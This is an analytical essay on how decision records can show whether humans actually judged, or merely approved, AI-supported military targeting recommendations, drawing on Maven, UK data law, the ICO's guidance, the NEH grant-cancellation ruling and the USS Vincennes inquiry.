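# Evidence of meaningful human judgement in AI-supported military decisions

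## How AI recommendations enter a military decision

A military decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it ran on complex decision trees. Current versions use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in satellite images, nominate targets, match weapons to them and draft plans of attack.

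The armed forces that use these systems say that a human still makes the decision. In March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he credited AI tools with turning hours or even days of work into seconds. Both statements may be true, but an outsider cannot learn from them whether somebody weighed the facts and could have refused, or authorised whatever came up on the screen. Only the records of a decision can settle that, and they are scattered across the stages the recommendation passed through.

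The output that reaches the decision-maker depends on what the software does. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish three functions, which one product can combine. Descriptive software collects and displays past data, predictive software extends past patterns to likely outcomes, and prescriptive software recommends a course of action. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study that includes the organisation's comments, gives sample descriptive and prescriptive outputs. The descriptive output labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The prescriptive one gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and advises a strike with long-range artillery. This output combines judgements about what the object is, whose it is, whether it is dangerous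 and what to do about it. The 85 per cent applies to the identification and the threat, but the advice to fire has no confidence figure.

Older software followed fixed rules. For example, it calculated an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gave the same answer. Machine learning compares new data with patterns in its training data and returns a probability, and users find it much harder to work out the reason for that result.

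### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which a military force sets aims, finds and checks targets, chooses the means of attack, strikes and assesses the result. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases. AI is used more in some of these phases than in others.

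The cycle starts when a headquarters sets goals, such as cutting off an enemy's ammunition. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that AI support at this level was probably more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may shape the goals indirectly.

Then staff identify targets, build target lists and choose the means of attack, and much of the AI is used at this stage. It helps sort the sensor data, because there is too much for staff to look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models therefore scan the images first and flag objects. Other software infers targets, and can nominate a person whose daily movements resemble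 those of people already under suspicion. Staff then match weapons to targets, which planners call weaponeering, by estimating what a given munition would do to the target. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. Staff also estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and some commentators think AI could improve that estimate. Software can also draft and rank whole courses of action.

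During the strike, AI helps update the target's position and shows which weapons are available. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. Afterwards, AI can help staff assess the damage, and a target that survived may go back on the list.

In practice, the phases overlap and feed back into one another. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in either earlier phase. A commander who approves a strike may be approving a target that software found, ranked and paired with a weapon before any request arrived. The time available also varies widely. The American cycle for planning daily air sorties takes 72 hours, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten it. A target that appears without warning leaves far less time.

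### What a Maven user sees

The American Maven Smart System (Maven) is the best-known example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to review drone video with software. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of footage. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analytics company, became the main contractor.

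A Maven user works from a map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a live satellite or drone feed, a yellow box appears around it, and an analyst can review the label. Maven can flag vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a boxed target and looks at nearby aircraft or other weapons, which an algorithm can propose and rank. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects on a video feed, all on the same platform.

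Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been added to these systems, so analysts can now question the data in plain English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven, has described models that help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

Before Maven, the same work ran through eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. By his account, Maven could leave people far more time to judge. But each transfer by hand also gave a person a chance to examine the target. The ICRC warns that when software merges many steps into one output, the human's role may shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan.

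The published figures suggest that much of the time saved has gone into handling more targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's working time for each decision.

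*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the Iran campaign. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that the total had passed 13,000 by mid-May and that Maven had more than 50,000 users. His statement gives two different measures of speed. In one passage, Maven and a companion data platform compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In another, the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region falls from weeks to hours. The figures may well describe different steps, but Stanley does not specify which step takes seconds, the detail that matters most for assessing human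 judgement.

There is less evidence about the quality of the decisions. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour because the interface lets humans validate the AI's labels. However, having that option does not show how often users do this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Meanwhile, all US combatant commands use Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). NATO acquired its own version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

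### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack targets with no further human action. A decision-support system produces output that a person has to interpret and act on. Blanchard and Bruun illustrate the difference with the example of a system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon that makes this error attacks unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system's error leads to harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

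This difference has kept decision support outside much of the rule-making. The main United Nations talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers have not settled whether this duty covers a program that only informs a decision. The ICRC argues that it does if the program is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. Governments have begun to widen the discussion, and a three-day UN meeting on military AI covered decision-support systems, according to Arms Control Today's *UN members discuss AI military domain* (2026), but the United States did not attend.

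Which of the two kinds a system belongs to also depends on how a force sets it up. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. In manual mode a human is "in the loop", meaning that the system does not engage until a person acts. A human "on the loop" supervises a system that will act unless the person intervenes. Human-machine teaming is a broader term for people and software sharing a task under either arrangement.

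Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The software's role has also grown beyond informing decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions that define an AI decision-support system, one of which is automating many of the steps that carry out a decision. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan draws on conversations with the company in May 2026 to describe how the platform can connect sensor to weapon once a human operator approves a target. In one example, the platform sends a message over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot is in the loop by any definition, but that does not establish what the pilot knows about the target.

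Even a person with time and information may defer to a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The ICRC considers over-reliance especially likely when the output fits what the user already expects. This will often happen in war, for example when a system draws a box around a weapons store for an analyst who is looking for one. Blanchard and Bruun fear that speed and automation bias together could make a decision-support system effectively an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends. Experiments can measure how often trained reviewers do this. Training is one possible remedy, but the U.S. Army has had to improvise it. In early 2026, instructors were developing a standard course for Maven operators, planned to last eight hours, according to the Army's *Army's Combined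 Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

### One decision, several people

Targeting is rarely done by one person at one screen, though the phrase "the human in the loop" implies that it is. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that is roughly right, they make, or fail to make, most of the judgements before a commander sees anything.

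Probasco describes how Maven moves work through the 18th Airborne Corps. It highlights images for intelligence analysts, then passes the work to the decision-makers who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a January 2023 exercise in which the corps and Central Command worked on shared targets from separate locations. The exercise showed that they could complete the approval and review of a sensitive target within two hours. The corps then sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. Maven restricts data and adapts its display to each user's role and clearance, so an analyst and a commander can open the same target and see different facts.

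The analyst has to establish what an object is. A weapons planner works out what would destroy it and what else the blast would damage. A legal adviser considers whether the object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The commander decides whether to attack and shares responsibility with superiors and others who plan the attack. AI can be used in all of these roles. Stanley told Congress that AI agents on the Pentagon's internal portal can provide real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of static manuals.

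A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A decision-support system flags a warehouse as a weapons store and recommends a strike, with a score of 0.87. The imagery of the building is 14 months old. The commander's screen shows three options, with the strike at the top. The commander has six minutes to decide and approves the strike.

The analyst may have noticed the date of the imagery and asked for a new satellite picture, which Stanley says commanders now get in minutes rather than hours. The analyst may then have learned that cloud covered the site and written down why the building probably still held weapons. In that case, the analyst exercised judgement and the commander had reason to rely on it, but a recording of the commander's screen alone would not show the analyst's work.

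Or perhaps the analyst accepted the label because 0.87 looked high. The weapons planner took the label as settled and calculated the blast. The legal adviser weighed the expected civilian harm against the value of destroying a weapons store, assuming the warehouse was one. The commander saw that three people had already signed. The file would hold four names, though none of them would have asked whether the warehouse had changed hands in the past 14 months.

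## How judging a decision differs from approving it

The four names on the warehouse file prove that four people authorised something, but not that any of them judged the matter. Judging means weighing the relevant facts and reasons oneself, with the ability and authority to decide otherwise. Mere approval means authorising a recommendation without weighing it, so a wrong recommendation would also have been approved. Judgement and mere approval often lead to the same result. If the warehouse really is full of rockets, a careful commander and a careless one will both approve the strike, and their files may look identical.

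A person can also exercise judgement and still decide badly. For example, a commander might weigh the evidence, overlook something and destroy a bakery. That decision would be bad and perhaps unlawful, but the commander would still have made it. Because the success or failure of a strike does not prove whether anyone exercised judgement, the evidence has to show how the person reached the decision.

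### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss this problem as meaningful human control, the demand that human involvement in the use of force be informed, effective and accountable, and more than a formal sign-off. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, but it still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

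*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a definition of such control. It argues that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, for example if their whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The definition builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process does not respond to reasons when, for example, agoraphobia stops someone from going out to help a person in the street, even though they see an excellent reason to do so. The paper applies this theory to a larger unit made up of people, software and screens, and arrives at two conditions for control.

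One condition, tracking, is that what the whole arrangement does responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. If children are at the target and their presence is a reason to hold fire, it must change what happens. The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her accountable for those effects.

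The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for the strike. Suppose the engineers behind the warehouse recommendation know that the score of 0.87 doesn't account for the imagery's age, but assume that commanders will take responsibility for strikes. Suppose also that the commander accepts that responsibility but overrates the score. Then nobody satisfies the condition, although everyone may have acted in good faith.

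Both conditions require less than the armed forces claim when they say that a human decides. The reasons that a system tracks may belong to its designers or to legislators, so a program that reliably left hospitals off its target lists could go some way towards satisfying the tracking condition even if the commander never checked them. Responsibility can also trace back to someone who did not weigh the reasons for a decision. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, and a commander who knowingly leaves the choice to software is responsible for the strike without having judged it. The claim that a human made the decision is supported only if the reasons for the strike moved the person who approved it.

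### The counterfactual test

For a single person, tracking means that the person would have decided differently if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this kind of test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief was knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts.

They illustrate this with a viewer who leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to fetch a coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving at match point and switches off, sure that he has won. Federer does win the real match, so the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A commander who approves the warehouse strike because the score is high is in the same position, even if the building does hold rockets.

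The test has two parts. The commander would have refused the attack if the warehouse had held flour, and would have approved it if the warehouse had held rockets and there had been no other reason not to attack. Both parts are needed because an officer who refuses everything responds to the facts no better than one who approves everything.

The facts must be ones the commander could have discovered. If the enemy moved the rockets out through a tunnel an hour ago, even the most careful commander would have approved the strike, and the failure lies in the intelligence. But if one call to the analyst would have revealed that the building had changed hands, a commander who would have approved the strike even after learning this did not judge whether the building was still a weapons store. The same commander may have thought hard about the school across the road, so it makes sense to apply the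 test to each point separately rather than to the decision as a whole.

A person can also respond to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, until researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. An officer who turns down every recommendation scored below 0.80 will record many refusals, but they depend only on the score and will be wrong when it is wrong.

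### How much a record proves

Nobody can rerun the commander's six minutes with flour in the warehouse. Planting known errors among recommendations comes close, and experiments of that kind can measure how often reviewers catch them, but they reveal how people tend to behave and not what one commander did on one day. For that, an investigator has only the decision record, meaning everything stored about the decision, from system logs and displays to messages and written reasons. Each item in it should move the investigator's opinion by a certain amount, and the likelihood ratio measures how much:

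likelihood ratio = P(record if the person judged) / P(record if the person merely approved)

The investigator starts with the odds, based on the other evidence, that the person judged the decision rather than merely approved it, and multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio above 1 favours judgement, a ratio below 1 favours mere approval, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Every approved strike has the commander's signature, whether or not the commander thought about the decision. The probability of finding a signature is therefore close to 1 in both cases, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities. An investigator who began with even odds that the commander had exercised judgement still has even odds after seeing the signature. Adding the signatures of the analyst, the weapons planner and the legal adviser does not help if each of them would have signed in either case, because multiplying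 the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged.

Now suppose the commander also typed a reason that was not in the system's output: a drone crew had watched men carry rockets into the building two days earlier. Suppose too (the numbers are invented) that 40 per cent of commanders who judge leave a reason of this kind, against 5 per cent of those who merely approve. The first figure is well below 100 because people in a hurry often write nothing down, and the second is above zero because a commander can paste in a line from the analyst's notes without weighing it. Such a reason is therefore 8 times as likely (0.40 / 0.05) from a commander who judged, so even odds that this commander judged become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

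In a hypothetical set of 200 approvals, commanders judged the decision in half the cases. The file gives a good reason for 40 of the judged approvals and 5 of the others, so 40 of the 45 approvals with a good reason were judged, or 89 per cent. Of the 155 without one, 60 were also judged, so a missing reason lowers the probability of judgement only from 50 to 39 per cent. With these numbers, a good reason is much stronger evidence than a missing one.

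The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one commander in ten judges the decision, the same typed reason raises the probability of judgement to 47 per cent, so mere approval remains slightly more likely. Even odds are probably too generous a starting assumption for a force that processes a thousand targeting decisions an hour.

Investigators also cannot multiply likelihood ratios as if every piece of evidence were independent. If the commander cites the drone sighting in the log and again in a message to headquarters, the second mention adds almost no evidence, because anyone who wrote the first would probably write the second, whether or not they had judged the decision.

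A record also becomes weaker evidence once people know that it counts. Suppose a headquarters makes the reason box compulsory and provides software that can fill it in. Perhaps 90 per cent of the commanders who judge will now cite an outside fact, and so will 75 per cent of those who merely approve (these figures are also invented). The ratio drops from 8 to 1.2. The files would look much better than before, but a cited fact would raise a 50 per cent chance that the commander judged the decision to only about 55 per cent.

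A similar case has already arisen in academic publishing. Loi (2026) argues in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that scholars who use AI should document the process so that readers can assess the human contribution. The paper includes such documentation, and AI models drafted that documentation under Loi's direction.

### How civilian law draws the line

Civilian courts and regulators have had to distinguish judgement from approval because European data-protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. A company can avoid these restrictions by showing that a human took part in the decision, so it has a reason to involve someone.

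Drivers for Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs, went to court in Amsterdam over the algorithms that managed, fined and dismissed them. Uber answered that humans had reviewed the results, and the lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused requests for information from three of the four drivers in the case, while the fourth had not shown enough to support the claim. Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding what the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

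Britain has since written the distinction into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), with full effect from 5 February 2026. The new Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The article does not define "meaningful", although ministers can specify by regulation which cases count.

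The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, has tried to fill the gap. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), has five criteria. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
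- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

An organisation can prove three of these criteria (influence, authority and training) with a job description and a certificate. The review and the attention to relevant facts are harder to prove, because they concern what the person did in each case. The ICO wants the human to meet the criteria in every decision, regards spot checks as insufficient, and tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. It also rules out counting the people who built the system, because they did their work long before the decision. On this point the regulator is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow a designer's reasons and understanding to count. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its note *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in 2026.

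ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the evidence on employers' use of hiring software pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. Most employers had told the regulator that they used the software for decision support, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In the report's case study, software grades candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green applications closely, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped. The manager had the same authority and the same screen throughout, but judged some candidates and merely approved the rejection of others. Evidence that a person generally does the job properly is therefore weak evidence that they judged a case the software had placed at the bottom of the list.

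For auditors, the ICO's *Human review* recommends a log of every case in which a reviewer rejects or changes the AI's decision, with the reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. This is a practical form of the counterfactual test, which checks whether the decision changes when the facts do.

### The cancelled grants

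The most detailed civilian evidence comes from an American case about research funding, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). On 7 May, a federal court ruled that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and lack of authority, not on any rule about human involvement in automated decisions. But to settle who had authority, the judge had to establish who had actually made the decision to cancel the grants.

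Two young officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, ran the review. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, with an explanation that had nothing to do with diversity. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the agency staff's ratings to produce the final lists.

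Anyone who weighed ChatGPT's explanation for the plastics grant would have had a reason to reject it. According to *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Sidley, the judge noted that there was no example of a human reviewing one of ChatGPT's explanations, disagreeing and acting differently. The lack of any such disagreement across more than a thousand grants, with errors as plain as this one, is strong evidence that nobody was checking.

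The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon rejected this based on the documents and called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". McDonald had asked Fox by email to spare grants with no DEI component, but had added that "it's your decision". The two officials refused, and DOGE staff then typed McDonald's signature and sent the letters themselves. McDonald later could not explain to lawyers why some grants had survived and others had not.

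McDonald had weighed some of the grants, and had disagreed with the software without knowing that it was involved, but he lacked the power to decide otherwise. The DOGE officials had that power in practice, but there is no sign that they weighed ChatGPT's explanations. Judgement requires both weighing a decision and having the power to change it. Each side had only one of these, so no one judged the decisions. A military file can hide the same split, for example when an analyst doubts a target and a commander approves it without hearing of the doubt.

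The judge might never have learned any of this, because the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The prompts and spreadsheets emerged only after the court ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents.

### Why these tests only partly fit war

The British statute has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reject button on the screen would probably be enough to pass this test. The warehouse commander would pass it without reading anything, but might well fail the ICO's. The Act also lets the police make a solely automated decision without the usual safeguards when national security or certain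 other reasons require it, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. This safeguard would not help with a strike on an occupied building, because the review would come after the strike.

Civilian law also relies on the affected person to complain. The Act's safeguards give people information about solely automated decisions and a chance to contest them, and both the Uber drivers and the grant holders obtained the records by suing. No one will notify the people in the warehouse, and their relatives are unlikely to obtain the targeting log. Even evidence as detailed as that in the New York case may therefore never reach anyone independent.

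Some military targets allow only minutes for review, whereas a hiring manager can usually put off an application until the next morning. The ICO's criteria suit a single reviewer handling a single file, but a strike passes through several people, each of whom may properly rely on the previous person's work.

The law of war requires an assessment of the particular circumstances, such as what a person is doing at the time of the attack. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that software which produces a finished target profile strips out this context, so the operator who authorises the profile cannot make the assessment, whatever their authority. This goes too far as a general claim. An analyst who receives a profile can still open the original images or order new ones, and Villar accepts that software which only presents information leaves room for judgement. But a civilian checklist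 could miss the problem of absent information. If nothing on the screen bears on whether a warehouse is in use, a trained officer with full authority who conscientiously considers everything shown will still not have judged that question.

The method does carry over. In Amsterdam, in New York and at the ICO, an organisation said that a human had decided, and the people assessing that claim examined what the human had done rather than relying on the job title or the signature.

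### Can any record prove a state of mind?

An obvious objection is that judgement happens in someone's head, while a record captures only what the person did. An experienced commander may judge the matter thoroughly in ten seconds of looking at the warehouse, see that everything fits and approve. Another may approve without thinking and then write three persuasive paragraphs. An assessor relying on the records might favour the second commander merely for writing well. People also reconstruct their reasons afterwards, often honestly. Loi argues that scholars tend to play down AI's part in the early stages of their work because they remember the later revisions better, and there is no obvious reason to think officers are different.

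The usual reply is that courts infer mental states from conduct all the time. A criminal court deciding whether a killing was intentional cannot look into the defendant's mind either, so it relies on what the defendant bought, said and did. McMahon preferred the emails to the sworn testimony of the man whose thinking was in question, although only he had direct knowledge of it.

The New York case only partly supports the reply, because whether McDonald could overrule DOGE depended mainly on his power and less on his private thoughts. The finding that nobody had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations is closer to what a military investigator would need. It rested on a prompt, spreadsheets, hours of questioning under oath and a pattern across more than a thousand grants. An investigator with one strike and one screen recording would have far less evidence. The Amsterdam case is a further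 warning, because two courts considered the same human reviews and reached opposite conclusions.

A better answer is that the counterfactual test measures a disposition, which is less private than a thought. Fischer and Ravizza imagine different circumstances to find out what the actual decision process was disposed to do. Engineers know that a fuse would blow under a heavy current, even if it never has, because they know how it is made and have tested others like it. Similarly, without knowing how the six minutes felt to the commander, an investigator can ask whether he or she had the date of the imagery, whether he or she opened it, and what he or she did the last time a recommendation was wrong.

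The answers still give only a probability, and how high it has to be depends on its use. The 89 per cent from the invented example would satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. It would not be enough for a criminal conviction, and it would be a poor basis for telling the public that humans always decide. A commander who judged in ten seconds and typed nothing cannot prove it from the file, which is the same as that of someone who never looked.

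## Records of the information presented

The date of the warehouse imagery may have been in a corner of the commander's screen, behind a menu, or only in a database that the commander never saw. In each case, someone could later claim that the date was available. To test that claim, an investigator has to establish separately what information existed, what the software used, what the screen displayed, and what the person opened.

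Suppose, as an invented addition to the case, that a satellite photographed bakery vans at the building's loading dock three weeks before the strike. If the targeting software never searched the archive that held the picture, the commander had no chance to judge it. If the software found the picture but dropped it in favour of a sharper, older one, the fault lies in the software or its settings. A commander who saw a thumbnail but never enlarged it had the chance to judge the picture and probably didn't take it. If the commander enlarged the picture and still approved the strike, the screen record can't show why.

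### What each log captures

No single log covers all the information that existed at the time of a decision, so an investigator has to compare the decision record with the archives of imagery, maps and reports as they stood then. Each archive needs to record when every item was created and when it was added, because a picture taken on Monday and uploaded on Thursday could not have been found there on Tuesday. The comparison shows what a search could have found, but it provides no evidence about the commander.

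The system has to log the source and date of every item behind its recommendation, along with its own version number. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that checks civilian systems against the European Union's AI Act, flags any log that lacks a link to the system version, because without it nobody could reproduce the result. It also checks that organisations keep logs for at least the six months the Act requires, but an inquiry into a strike could easily start later than that.

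Recording the display requires either a video of the screen or a saved state from which the software can redraw it. A saved state must include the zoom level, the map layers switched on and the user's role, since systems such as Maven show different facts to different users. A saved state is easier to search than video, but a later version of the software may redraw it differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes replay tools and unalterable logs for overseers of air-traffic control, and lists ways they fail: data may arrive late, be visible to overseers only in aggregate, or be impossible to trace from one system to the next. Untraceable data would do the most harm in targeting, where one target passes from analyst to planner to lawyer to commander.

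Clicks, zooms and scrolling show what the person opened and for how long. In trials, researchers can add eye tracking, which uses a camera to estimate where someone is looking, to check whether users ever look at a detail such as the date. But people can look at a number without taking it in, or learn it from a colleague without looking at the screen.

Designers often leave out a record of what the approver opened. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running networks of AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. It would record who gave approval, when, with what authority and with what changes, as well as what information the system presented, but its list does not include what the approver opened.

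### USS Vincennes

The best-documented gap between what a display showed and what its users believed long predates today's AI. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked many aircraft at once and recorded the data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

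The airliner sent a civilian identification code throughout its flight. About three minutes after take-off, an operator on the cruiser saw a military code on a separate instrument. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but that the instrument stayed set to receive signals from the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The operator announced a possible F-14, a type of fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and a colleague gave the aircraft that label on the ship's large screens. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

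The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off when it reached that distance. When it was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began to report that it was losing altitude. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed these reports on without checking them, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, Rogers decided to fire.

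The tapes show that the airliner kept climbing. It was at 7,000 feet when it was 29 miles away, at 12,000 feet at 14 miles, and at 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the first missile left the ship. One crew member remembered 7,800 feet at 10 miles and told the inquiry that he could not get the figure out of his mind. Another remembered the same altitude at 6 miles. Fogarty traced this second memory to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea.

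The crew's version reached the public first, and without the tapes it might have remained the official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor.

### What the tapes prove about display and attention

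Analysts could reconstruct which buttons operators pressed at the command-and-decision consoles and which readings were available to them. To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft, which the crew called hooking, and then read a small text display. The petty officer had hooked the airliner early in its flight. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that this operator's display would have shown a steadily rising altitude during the reports of a descent. The tapes therefore place the error somewhere between the operator's display and what the captain heard.

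The records do not explain why crew members thought the aircraft was descending. Navy medical specialists told Fogarty that stress may have led the petty officer to fit the data to an expected attack, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out only the range, which really was falling, and that listeners mistook the numbers for altitudes.

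Rogers later offered a different explanation, which Dotterway tested against the published data in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). The cruiser had first labelled the airliner as track 4474. When a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis adopted the new number without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the number 4474 to an American attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. By this account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the number, and the answer described the attack jet, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

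One entry on the tapes supports the track-number story. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator hooked track 4474 for five seconds and got readings for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which never exceeded 385 knots in the published readings. But a five-second hook doesn't prove that anyone passed the figures to Rogers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* objects that Rogers had announced the intention to fire before the old number reappeared. The mix-up therefore can't have caused the announcement, though it could still have affected what Rogers heard in the last minute. The Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, tells the story as fact, but one logged hook isn't enough to establish it.

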